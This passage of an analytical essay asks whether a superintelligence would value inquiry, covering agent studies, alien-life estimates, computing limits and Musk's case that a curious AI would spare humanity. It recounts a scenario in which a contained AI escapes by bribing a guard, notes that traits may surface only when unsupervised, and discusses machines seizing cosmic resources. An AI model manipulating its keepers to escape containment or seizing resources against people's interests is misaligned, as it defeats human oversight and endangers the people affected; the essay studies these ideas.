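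The agents looked at the records in 97% of these runs, but in 80% they wrote nothing and continued until they ran out of turns or time. Fewer than one run in five led to a document or a task that the agent had set itself. Over the whole study, which included runs with a set task, agents spent 27% of their turns rereading files. The files could change only if the agent changed them, so an agent seeking information would have expected to gain almost nothing from rereading them. One Llama agent spent 36 of its 50 turns listing the contents of folders.

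Most of these models were small or old by late 2026, so the study can't show what the best systems would do. It also gave them no way to ask a question, and in about a third of the open-ended runs the agent stated that it needed an instruction. Waiting for instructions may be good behaviour in an assistant, since people who give one access to their files don't usually want it to start its own project. Training can produce this habit of waiting, just as it may produce curiosity.

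### What might carry over to a superintelligence

Claude Sonnet 4 was tested in both Szeider's study and the public-service one. In Szeider's study, it was told that it could do what it wanted, and it studied and philosophised about its own mind. In the public-service study, it often read each file once and then stopped, sometimes after writing a summary. If different surroundings and instructions can change one model's behaviour this much, predicting what a superintelligence would do from either study is risky, because its surroundings would be much less familiar.

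A superintelligence would probably be trained differently too, in ways that might both strengthen and weaken a taste for inquiry. Companies that want automated researchers will reward models for long investigations, which could strengthen the taste along with the skill. They will also want to stop those models from pursuing questions of their own, because computing time is expensive and customers pay for answers to their own questions. If a taste for inquiry costs a developer money, the developer will probably try to train it out early, but may not succeed if the taste appears only when nobody is supervising.

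A more basic problem is that none of these agents had to give up anything to explore. They had free time and nothing else to do with it. A superintelligence with other goals would have to divert matter and energy from those goals to study a question that didn't help with them. Similarly, a person who reads about volcanoes in a waiting room might not give up a week's pay to do so. Researchers could give an agent a job and a fixed budget, and let it spend part of the budget on a question that it knew was unrelated to the job and could never be useful. They could repeat this at several stages of training, without describing the agent as curious or urging it to continue. If the agent spent more on the useless question as training went on, that would be much better evidence that training had given it a taste for inquiry than anything it does in its free time.

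## Searching for extraterrestrial life

A superintelligence whose goal was to make paperclips would have little reason to look for microbes under the ice of Europa. It could still put enormous effort into looking for alien civilisations, because they might already be using the matter it wanted.

### Reasons to look

| Reason | Goals that make it strong | Do microbes matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals for resources | Any goal that always benefits from more matter or energy | Only as a clue |
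| Threats | Nearly any goal that takes time | Only as a clue |
| Trade | Goals that others could help with | No |
| Evidence about its own origins and future | Goals that depend on lasting a long time | Yes |
| Curiosity | Knowledge as a final goal | Yes |

A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible could expand slowly and waste little energy if it had the universe to itself. If another civilisation was heading for the same galaxies, the machine might lose any that it reached second. A machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips would not compete for galaxies, but it should still look out for threats, because a civilisation that dismantled the solar system might also take the paperclips.

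Civilisations thousands of light years apart could hardly trade metals, but if they could understand each other's offers, they could trade proofs, designs and historical records at the speed of light. A superintelligence seeking knowledge might learn more from this than from any experiment, since the other civilisation might have been doing research for a billion years.

Alien life would also be evidence about how a superintelligence came to exist and how long it might last. Earth is the only known case of life beginning and leading to technology, and we can't tell from one case whether that is typical or rare. Finding microbes that arose independently of life on Earth would help answer that.

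Only a machine that valued knowledge for its own sake, or took orders from curious people, would want to study those microbes regardless of what came of it. When Elon Musk introduced his company xAI in 2023, he described its purpose as "just trying to understand the universe" and asked why there was no "massive evidence of aliens", as McBride and Metz reported in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (2023).

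### The chance that anyone is there

How much a search is worth depends on how likely it is to find somebody. Most estimates start from the Drake equation:

N = R* · f_p · n_e · f_l · f_i · f_c · L

N is the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect. R* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the share of them with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. Life begins on a share f_l of the habitable planets, intelligence develops on a share f_i of those with life, and a share f_c of the intelligent species become detectable and stay so for L years on average.

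People usually enter one best guess for each factor in the Drake equation. The result often implies that the galaxy should contain many civilisations, yet we see none, which is the Fermi paradox. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from treating the guesses as certain.

Sandberg and colleagues give an example with nine invented factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its best guess of 0.1, their product is one civilisation per billion stars. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it had none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But when the researchers repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty in 21% of cases.

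The average is 100 civilisations either way. With ranges, most of that average comes from the minority of draws that give hundreds or thousands, while about a quarter give an expected number below one. The effect is easier to see with a single very uncertain factor. Suppose that life begins either on one habitable planet in ten or on one in 10³⁰, and that the two rates are equally likely. The average is one planet in 20, which suggests a crowded galaxy, yet there is an even chance that we are alone.

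Sandberg and colleagues think our ignorance about the origin of life is of this kind. They centre their estimate on one origin per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Their mean estimate for the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. They put the probability that we are alone in the galaxy at 52%, and in the observable universe at 38%.

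Those figures do not take into account that we have seen no other civilizations. Doing so raises them to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe, depending on the observation used. The absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy makes the most difference, while radio searches of nearby stars make little.

The exact percentages deserve little trust, because the spread of 50 orders of magnitude rests on judgement rather than measurement. The general result is more reliable, since the probability of an empty galaxy is still 41% even with the most optimistic published value for every other factor. At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that we need to assume life and consciousness are extremely rare and "it might only be us" (reported in Rogelberg (2026), *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*). The estimate makes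 that a serious possibility but gives no reason to assume it.

Finding microbes that arose independently of life on Earth would change the estimate far more than another radio search. If life capable of further evolution began on nearly every habitable planet, and the other ranges stayed the same, the median would rise from 0.32 to about 3,000 civilisations. The probability of an empty galaxy, before accounting for the lack of detected signals, would fall from 52% to about 10%. Even a superintelligence that only wanted to make paperclips should therefore take some interest in alien microbes, because they would help it estimate how many rivals it might face.

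The discovery would also be ominous. At present, the most likely explanation for the silence is that life seldom begins, so the silence is weak evidence about how long civilisations last. Sandberg and colleagues say this could change if the uncertainty about the early steps shrank below about seven orders of magnitude. The silence would then be stronger evidence that civilisations die out early or never leave home.

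Two possible signs of extraterrestrial life drew wide attention in 2025. In April, a Cambridge-led team reported hints of dimethyl sulphide, a gas that on Earth comes mainly from living things, in the atmosphere of the distant planet K2-18 b. The signal did not meet the usual standard for a discovery, and other teams that reanalysed the data were not convinced. In September, NASA announced that its Perseverance rover had sampled a Martian rock with spots of iron minerals that either microbes or non-biological chemistry might have made. Even confirmed life on Mars would be ambiguous evidence about how often life begins, since meteorites could have carried microbes between Mars and Earth.

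### Civilisations that expand

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different question, which is why humans are here so early when the universe is 13.8 billion years old and some stars will last for trillions of years.

Their puzzle depends on "hard steps". Suppose evolution must complete n steps in order, each so unlikely that it would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one step is then roughly proportional to the time available, T, and the chance of completing all of them is roughly proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has about 64 times the chance. Most civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of advanced life would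 appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" explains our early arrival by a limit on when civilisations like ours can arise. "Loud" civilisations expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent newcomers from arising there. If they will soon fill the universe, newcomers like us can only arise early, while it still looks empty.

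The model has three inputs:

- **The number of hard steps** comes from Earth's history. On average, n hard steps divide the available time into n + 1 equal parts. Earth's window for complex life is about 5.4 billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12 or 13 steps, and about 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests four. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle value.
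- **The rate at which loud civilisations appear** comes from today's date, which they treat as a typical time for one to begin.
- **The speed of expansion** comes from the empty sky. If loud civilisations spread slowly, we should see their territories as patches much larger than the full moon. If they spread at nearly the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, so few observers have time to see them coming. Hanson and colleagues infer a speed of more than half that of light.

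On these inputs, loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. A paperclip maker could use these estimates to predict where its territory would end. Finding a quiet civilisation nearby is also unlikely under the model. With six hard steps, we should expect another civilisation to have existed in our galaxy only if quiet civilisations outnumber loud ones by more than 10,000 to one.

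The hard steps are the most disputed part. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions whether they are needed to explain why humans appeared so late in Earth's habitable period. Environmental conditions might have delayed intelligent life until recently, which would make its appearance more predictable than the model implies. Without several hard steps, the date of humanity's appearance looks much less surprising, and the case for a deadline weakens.

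I also think the model depends heavily on today's date. Hanson and colleagues compare using the date to judging a planet's gravity by how high you could jump, which is informative even if you never jump. But the date is a sample of when loud civilisations begin only if civilisations like ours sometimes become loud. If none ever does, we are early for some other reason, perhaps because planets around small stars are uninhabitable. Hanson and colleagues answer that this explanation assumes life must follow a path like Earth's.

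*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) challenges the assumption that civilisations would keep expanding through space, because exponential growth may not be sustainable for any of them. This limit would explain why we haven't detected other civilisations only if it stopped nearly all of them. Steady expansion also doesn't have to be exponential. A territory that spreads at constant speed grows with the cube of time, so doubling its age makes it eight times as large.

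Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, leaves out the hard steps altogether. His model needs only the rate at which galaxies launch something that spreads, such as self-copying probes, the speed at which it spreads, and the earliest date at which it could start. The share of galaxies it has reached is

f = 1 − exp(−X_self − X_wave)

where X_self is the expected number of launches within a given galaxy and X_wave is the expected number of waves that have arrived from other galaxies. X_wave grows with the cube of the speed, because each wave fills a sphere. If launches could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and the waves travel at a tenth of the speed of light, one launch per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. At nearly the speed of light, one per billion galaxies would be enough. A superintelligence could thus think rivals extremely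 improbable in any particular galaxy and still expect to meet some.

### Telescopes, probes and simulations

Telescopes can search the most space. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that astronomers could detect radiation like the radiation we emit from about 60 light years away, and transmissions like our most powerful deliberate ones from up to about 4,800 light years. Larger operations are easier to see, but a survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the galaxy's starlight.

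A telescope shows the past. Suppose a civilisation a billion light years away starts to expand towards us at half the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, its light takes a billion years to arrive and its ships take two billion, so we get a billion years' warning. At 90% of the speed of light, the warning shrinks to about 110 million years. A superintelligence that saw an empty galaxy could not conclude that it would still be empty when its own ships arrived.

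Probes are slower, but they can drill through ice and look under rocks, which makes them the best way to find microbes. Most published estimates for settling the whole galaxy are around ten million years. A paperclip maker would be sending machines to other stars anyway, so it could add a few instruments and search for life with few extra resources. A knowledge seeker would have to launch the probes just to search, and the energy they used would be a drawback of the search.

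Simulation could help determine how often chemistry produces life, the factor that telescopes do least to settle, though it can't show whether a particular planet has life. A superintelligence could simulate young planets, or find shortcuts that avoid following every molecule. If life begins on only one planet in 10³⁰, waiting for it to appear in a simulation would be hopeless, so the superintelligence would have to calculate the probability of each step instead. It could also simulate how civilisations develop, to learn what goals they tend to end up with.

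### What other civilisations might want

Those goals could matter even if the civilisations are too far away ever to meet. In the draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" for the being or beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, other superintelligences, a god, or somebody running our world as a simulation. He thinks a host probably exists, because there are several independent ways for one to exist. For example, an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations, though he says it is arguably unlikely that the observable universe contains any.

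Bostrom suggests that beings who can never reach us might still influence what happens here through prediction. Suppose a distant superintelligence wants to calculate pi, ours wants to make paperclips, and each can work out roughly how the other would think. If each helps the other only when it predicts that the other would do the same, both have a reason to cooperate without exchanging any signal. The distant machine makes some paperclips, and ours calculates some digits of pi.

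Among many civilisations, arrangements like this could become general norms. A machine with almost any final goal might follow them out of self-interest. Bostrom also offers moral reasons to follow them, such as a guest's reason to follow the host's rules, but those would influence only a machine with moral motives. He argues that we should build a superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen" that respects such norms, and he expects it to be better than we are at discovering them.

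If he is right, a superintelligence would have a practical reason to study how minds develop throughout the cosmos, including in places it could never observe. The study could be very large, since the best use of every galaxy it controlled might depend on the results.

It is hard to say what the host wants, because its members might want opposite things, and Bostrom allows for a host whose members work at cross purposes. The cooperation between the two machines also requires each to predict the other accurately without ever observing it. A machine that considered only what its actions cause would have no reason to make the bargain, because its actions could not change what happened beyond its reach.

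### The danger of being noticed

Kent (2011) suggests in *Too Damned Quiet?* that the sky may be silent because species that advertise themselves tend to be wiped out. He adds that intelligent species might reasonably keep quiet whether or not the danger is real.

A superintelligence could listen for signals without revealing much, but transmitters, swarms of probes and large structures around stars could all expose it. Hiding would suit a machine with a small goal but would be nearly impossible for one that meant to convert whole galaxies into paperclips. Such a machine might do better to expand as fast as it could.

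One problem with Kent's explanation is that anyone able to destroy distant species quickly would probably need machines spread across the galaxy already, and could have taken the solar system long ago. Another is that hunting may not work very well. Kipping cites Duncan Forgan's research on an older suggestion that some civilisations build probes to prey on other probes. Forgan found that the predators would generally not reduce the number of probes by much.

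In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) criticize many discussions of contact for assuming a single scenario based on the author's own hopes and fears. Contact could happen in many ways, and its consequences would vary just as widely.

### Harmful messages

Listening for signals has dangers too. Richard Carrigan, a physicist at Fermilab, warned in *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004) that a signal from space might contain harmful information, and he returned to the subject in a 2006 paper. In a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006), he points out that a sender using few resources could transmit a message so large that its "underlying intent" would not be apparent.

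According to Cosmos, Carrigan acknowledged the objection that aliens could not write a virus for computers they had never seen. But they might not need to know anything about our computers if they could persuade us to run the program ourselves.

Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, explain how an extraterrestrial message could endanger its recipients. People could print a short message or a simple picture and study it on paper, where only its meaning could do harm. A long message would probably arrive compressed, and the program for unpacking it would have far too many steps to carry out by hand, so people would have to run it on a computer.

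Hippke and Learned imagine a message that offers a galactic library in the form of an AI, with instructions for running it. Cautious researchers build a computer for the AI on the moon and surround the computer with remote-controlled fusion bombs. The AI offers them a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power, which seems reasonable. One night it offers the cure to a guard whose daughter is dying. Hippke and Learned argue that if the AI has some chance of escaping in any given period, it will eventually escape.

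That conclusion holds only if the chance doesn't shrink quickly enough. If the AI had a 1% chance of escaping in the first year, and that chance halved every year after, its total chance of ever escaping would stay below 2%. The researchers could also switch it off after a week. But Hippke and Learned need only the weaker claim that nobody can guarantee such a message is safe, and that seems right. They still strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large.

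Astronomers' rules for handling a detection mostly favour sharing. Hippke and Learned quote a declaration that recordings should be available to the scientific community, which would make a dangerous message hard to contain. Supercluster quotes a later draft declaration that calls for "safe, reliable and resilient handling of data" and for storing as much data as possible.

A superintelligence would have no human guard whom the message could sway by offering to save a dying daughter, and it could examine the program far more thoroughly than we could. But the sender might be even more capable, and no general method can predict what every possible program will do. A machine with a modest goal could delete the message. A machine that seeks information would find that much harder, because the message might contain another civilisation's library, with more bits than anything else within reach.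 It would refuse to open the library only if it already suspected a trap.

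## How much matter and energy unlimited research could use

A library that arrived by radio would provide knowledge for unusually little work. Most answers take more, and in September 2026 researchers published careful measurements of the resources an AI system needed to get some.

### What a proof costs today

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built a test from 68 unsolved mathematical problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues such problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that each of five models got one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none.

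Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a solution costs about $10,000 on average, at $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate. They gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, which brought the number of problems solved to five and total spending to more than $220,000. Astra solved one problem on all six attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 each. It solved none of 56 others in a combined 172 attempts, including those in the main run.

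The returns diminished faster than the headline figures suggest. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom calculated its spending using an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Each failed attempt actually cost about $550, so the main run probably cost nearer $37,000 than the $20,000 they report. In that run Astra also disproved a third problem for $405, but the result didn't count because it was over budget. On these figures, the first three problems cost about $12,000 each and the next two more than $90,000 each.

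Those returns are for one system, though. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Astra had failed to solve 12 of those 17. The test also measures only the cost of answering questions. An open-ended researcher would also have to find the right questions, which Adamczewski and Bloom point out is often the harder part of mathematics.

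The price of a solution gives only an upper limit on the electricity it used. If the whole $10,000 had gone on power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a solution would have taken 100,000 kilowatt-hours. The true figure must be far lower, because the price also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used roughly 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, which is about 1.5% of all electricity and an average of about 47 billion watts.

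The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, some 8,000 trillion times as much. Even if each solution took 100,000 kilowatt-hours, that could power about a thousand trillion solutions a second. Bloom's website had 652 unsolved problems in August. A superintelligence with the Sun's power would run out of such problems almost at once, and would need that much energy only for much harder ones.

### Landauer's limit

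Physics sets a minimum price for one step in computing, which is erasing information. To erase a bit, a computer resets it to zero whether it held a 0 or a 1, so two possible states become one. The laws of thermodynamics don't let that disorder vanish, and a computer normally gets rid of it as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy this takes:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat, measured in kelvins above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The Sun's output would therefore pay for

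3.8 × 10²⁶ / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second

Today's chips use thousands of times the minimum energy for each elementary operation, so better engineering could save a great deal of energy. But a machine would still have to radiate its heat into space. If it used the Sun's whole output and radiated the heat at 300 K, it would need a shell around the Sun with a radius about 1.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun.

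Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, not to computing as such. A computer can save every intermediate result, copy out its answer and then run all its steps backwards, which returns it to its starting state without erasing anything. But Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that even a computer built this way has to erase bits when it corrects errors or makes blank memory. An agent that keeps learning needs blank memory to store what it learns.

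By this measure, storing knowledge takes very little energy. If a program of a billion bits described our universe, a machine at room temperature could clear enough memory to hold it using about three trillionths of a joule. Doing the experiments to find the universe's laws and working out what those laws imply would take much more energy.

### An accelerator for quantum gravity

The most expensive experiment that physicists have seriously discussed is a direct test of quantum gravity. Its effects should become strong when particles collide at the Planck energy, about 1.22 × 10²⁸ electronvolts. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by crossing one volt, so the length of a straight accelerator is the energy it has to reach divided by its volts per metre. At 100 million volts per metre,

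1.22 × 10²⁸ / 10⁸ = 1.22 × 10²⁰ metres

which is about 13,000 light years, or roughly an eighth of the width of our galaxy. A stronger field would shorten the machine.

| Volts per metre | Length needed |
|---|---|
| 10 million, typical of existing straight accelerators | 130,000 light years |
| 100 million | 13,000 light years |
| 10 billion, about the most that ordinary matter can withstand | 130 light years |
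| 1.3 × 10¹⁸, where empty space begins to break down into particles | 9 million kilometres |

In *Is the Planck Momentum Attainable?*, Casher and Nussinov argued in the 1990s that no accelerator could bring a particle to the Planck energy. They concluded that every design they considered would be larger than the universe, too fragile, too hard to control, or so dense that it collapsed into a black hole. In a ring, particles radiate energy as they turn, and even a ring the size of the observable universe would leave a proton about 300,000 times short. In a straight machine, the electric field of a particle near the Planck energy would create so many new particles in the walls that the pipe would have to be at least 1,000 kilometres across, with walls about as thick. Even the version about 100 light years long would weigh as much as 20,000 Suns.

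Steering the particle would be even harder. If it wobbled by more than about a tenth of the width of an atom, it would radiate away too much energy. A station along the pipe could not measure an error and signal the next station in time to correct it, because the particle would arrive almost as soon as the signal.

Lacki (2015), in *SETI at Planck Energy*, replies that the impossibility argument assumes that large amounts of matter cannot move at nearly the speed of light. Astronomers now have strong evidence that gamma-ray bursts, the brightest explosions known, eject matter at such speeds. An accelerator carried along in such a flow could produce particles with well below the Planck energy, as measured from the accelerator, because the flow's motion would supply the rest. Lacki concludes that reaching the Planck energy is "technically allowed if extremely difficult".

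Lacki seems to be right, at least about the impossibility argument. Casher and Nussinov dismissed fast-moving laboratories because they calculated that a rocket would need 10¹⁷ solar masses to bring 100 kilograms to about 99.5% of the speed of light, even if it turned its fuel entirely into light. That figure looks like a mistake, since the standard equation for such a rocket gives a starting mass of about two tonnes. But showing that no known law forbids a machine doesn't show how to build one, and Lacki does not solve the steering problem.

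His estimate of the energy needed to run the collider matters more here. If it used protons, only about one collision in 10⁴¹ would show the physics of interest, and the energy of the rest would be wasted. Seeing a single useful event would take roughly 100 times the energy contained in the Sun's mass. The Sun will turn less than a thousandth of its mass into light during its lifetime, so this is more than the lifetime output of 100,000 Suns. Neutrinos interact so rarely that a collider using them would waste much less energy, and a tenth of the Moon's mass-energy might be enough. That is still tens of thousands of years of the Sun's output. Neutrinos also have no electric charge, so no accelerator can push them directly.

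Lacki suggests that an alien civilisation might build something on this scale out of curiosity, and proposes looking for the neutrinos it would give off. Existing searches imply that any such sources as powerful as a galaxy are at least 100 to 300 million light years apart on average, if they are long-lived and emit in all directions. This is only weak evidence against the idea that advanced minds usually pursue physics whatever resources it takes, because there may be very few advanced minds.

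### What the expansion of the universe takes away

A researcher with cosmic resources would also have to decide when to use them. The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves a galaxy today will never reach us if the galaxy is far enough away. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already that far away, and we see them only by light they emitted long ago.

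Krauss and Scherrer (2007), in *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology*, worked out what future astronomers will be able to learn about the universe. In about 100 billion years, everything outside our local group of galaxies will be out of sight, including everything whose motion would show that the universe is expanding. The radiation left over from the Big Bang will be about a trillion times weaker, and later its waves will become so long that the thin gas inside our galaxy blocks them. Stars will have made so much helium and destroyed so much deuterium that the mix of elements no longer reveals a hot beginning. Astronomers who started from scratch in that era would probably conclude that they lived in a single galaxy surrounded by endless empty space.

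That gives a knowledge seeker a reason to look early, but the deadline is about seven times the present age of the universe, and it applies only to unrecorded evidence. A superintelligence could survey the sky and keep the data for as long as it liked, although no survey can answer every question that might come up later.

The amount of matter within reach is also shrinking. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. Something leaving today at the speed of light could reach a region with a radius of about 16 billion light years, and each year of delay shortens that radius by about one light year. A one-year delay therefore puts about one in five billion of those stars out of reach. That is nearly 400 billion stars, about twice as many as in our galaxy, but even a million-year delay would lose only about 0.02% of the total.

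The amount of matter a civilisation can reach depends much more on how fast it expands than on when it starts. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation expanding at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 36 times as much mass as one expanding at 50%. An agent might therefore reach more matter by spending another million years designing faster ships than by leaving immediately.

It is less clear that a knowledge seeker would want all this matter. The expansion of the universe separates clusters of galaxies until they permanently lose contact. An agent that wants paperclips would still value those made in a lost cluster, but a knowledge seeker at home could never learn of discoveries made there. Sandberg and colleagues note that distant settlements are worth much less to a civilisation that values shared knowledge. Such a civilisation could instead bring matter home, burning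 part of it as fuel. On optimistic assumptions, about 8% of the reachable mass would arrive, which is still some 2,700 times the mass of a typical supercluster, a group of many thousands of galaxies.

### Whether to wait for a colder universe

Landauer's formula seems to give a reason to delay computation. The energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature, and the universe is cooling. The radiation that fills space is now just under 3 K. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will settle near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K in about 1.4 trillion years, so a joule saved until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. The energy in Earth's mass alone would then support more computation than the energy in the whole observable universe would today.

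They suggest that advanced civilisations might therefore gather resources, shut down almost everything and wait. They call this aestivation, the word for the sleep of some animals through hot summers, and suggest it may be why we see no aliens. The wait need not last the full 1.4 trillion years, because cooling helps less once the universe falls below about 10⁻⁸ K, in some 270 billion years. Below that temperature, quantum effects rather than heat cause most memory errors.

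The two arguments about timing are more compatible than they first seem. A civilisation has to observe early, while there is something to observe, but it can do the calculations later. Sandberg and colleagues assume that an old civilisation has already seen most of what there is to see in today's universe, and they allow for some exploration while the rest of the civilisation sleeps.

However, in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) identified a serious flaw in the argument for waiting. The argument assumes that a computer has to dump its waste heat into the radiation that fills space. Today's universe contains many other places to put it, because stars, planets and gas clouds are at very different temperatures. An engine can run on the heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one, use that power to erase bits, and put the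 disorder into the cold body until the two reach the same temperature.

An ideal engine of this kind erases the same number of bits whether it runs now or in a trillion years, since it never touches the background radiation. An agent therefore gains from waiting for the colder distant future only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Before that point, Bennett and colleagues argue, the universe's cooling gives an agent an extra reason to seize matter, even inert matter at a uniform temperature. It could build insulated boxes, trap some of today's radiation in them, and exploit the temperature difference once the surroundings have cooled.

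This is convincing for an agent with nearly perfect engines. A cruder machine that radiated its heat into space would still waste energy it could have used better later. Bennett and colleagues also warn that their model leaves out much of cosmology, including the limited amount of radiation available to absorb the heat, which could undermine both sides' conclusions. The two sides disagree about when to spend resources, not when to acquire them. Even the aestivating civilisation expands first, because anything it leaves behind may drift out of reach or be taken by others.

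### When research stops being worth it

A charity that valued each Erdős solution at $50,000 would have found the first three worth what they cost, but not the next two. An agent that wants answers as a means to other goals faces the same kind of choice, because it weighs the next experiment against other uses of the same matter.

Suppose a paperclip maker has M units of resources, spends R of them on research and uses the rest to make paperclips. Suppose also that every tenfold increase in research makes production 1% more efficient. Its output is then proportional to

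(M − R) · Rᵃ, where a = log₁₀ 1.01 ≈ 0.0043

Output is greatest when the machine devotes R = aM / (1 + a) to research, which is about 0.43% of everything it has. That share is the same whether it owns one planet or a billion galaxies, so with a billion galaxies it would devote more than four million of them to research. If each tenfold increase in research resources doubled its efficiency, the share would be 23%.

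Efficiency presumably can't rise forever, because there must be some best possible way to make a paperclip. If doubling the research halves the remaining gap between current and maximum efficiency, the ideal amount of matter to use for research grows with the square root of the machine's total supply. A machine with 100 times as much matter would use only ten times as much for research, and the share used for research would shrink towards zero as the supply grew. The cheesecake machine that experiments with one galaxy in a billion would fit this pattern.

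An agent that wants only knowledge, as an end in itself, has no other use for its resources. If each tenfold increase in resources brought it only ten more bits, going from a tenth of a galaxy to a whole one would teach it no more than going from one gram of matter to ten. It would still use the whole galaxy to gain those ten bits. Diminishing returns affect the order in which it works. It would sequence genomes and run small laboratory tests long before it built a Planck accelerator, but it would eventually build the accelerator if it still expected to learn something from it.

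An agent that seeks only information would stop consuming resources if there were truly nothing left to learn, or if its goal penalized consuming them. Limits on what it can learn don't stop it in practice, because its expected gains fall towards zero without necessarily reaching it. Even a very small gain is enough reason to consume a star that the agent has no other use for.

### Earth's share

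Earth needs very little of the solar system's energy and matter. It intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light and has about 0.2% of the mass of the planets. A machine could therefore take 99.9999999% of the sunlight and dismantle every other planet while leaving Earth its daylight and all of its matter. It would have to leave the Sun in place, because removing much of the Sun's mass would loosen Earth's orbit, but a machine with access to the whole galaxy would lose little by doing so.

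An agent that always prefers more computation would still have a reason to use Earth's share of the Sun's output, even though that share is only one part in 2.2 billion. It could power about 6 × 10³⁷ bit erasures a second at room temperature.

Earth could also be harmed even if the machine took nothing from it. Suppose the machine built the shell described above and left a gap in its equipment so that Earth still got its normal sunlight. Heat from the inside of the shell would also reach Earth from every direction. To radiate away both this heat and the sunlight, Earth's surface would have to warm to at least 60 °C. Insulating the inside of the shell would solve the problem, but the machine would do this only if it took Earth into account. A single dangerous experiment could also do harm, however little matter and energy it used.

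The order in which a machine acquired its resources might matter most. A superintelligence built on Earth would start with Earth's mines, power stations and rivers, and until it had factories in space, nearly all the matter it could use would be on Earth. It could limit itself to a small part of that and expand more slowly. If this delayed its ships by a thousand years, it would lose about one in five million of the stars it could otherwise have reached. It would accept this small loss only if its goals gave it some reason to keep Earth as it is.

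## Whether a curious superintelligence would spare humanity

Elon Musk thinks curiosity would give a superintelligence a reason to keep Earth and its people. When he introduced xAI in 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He expected a superintelligence to find humanity more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined. He preferred this approach to giving an AI moral rules, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

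### Musk's argument

Musk gave a fuller version in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI that tries to understand the universe must be curious about everything in it, including what will become of humanity.
2. Humanity is more interesting than rocks, such as those on Mars.
3. Removing humanity would gain the AI very few resources and lose it a great deal of information.
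4. Therefore, an AI that tries to understand the universe would keep humanity and want to see it develop.

Musk told Patel that xAI's model, Grok, might not stick to this mission, and that "these things are only probabilities, they're not certainties". He also conceded that people would not be in control, saying it would be foolish to assume that anyone could control machines if they had a million times as much intelligence as living things. On this view, people would survive only because the AI's values led it to keep them.

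Musk made much the same case in an interview that aired in October 2026, described in HK01's *馬斯克料超級AI難受控 智慧達人類百萬倍 如黑猩猩難指揮人類*. He added that a superintelligence might have little interest in ruling people, just as people seldom interfere with chimpanzees in the forest. He is not sure that any of this will work. Népszava's *Elon Musk*, a Hungarian report on a July interview, notes that he did not withdraw his earlier estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

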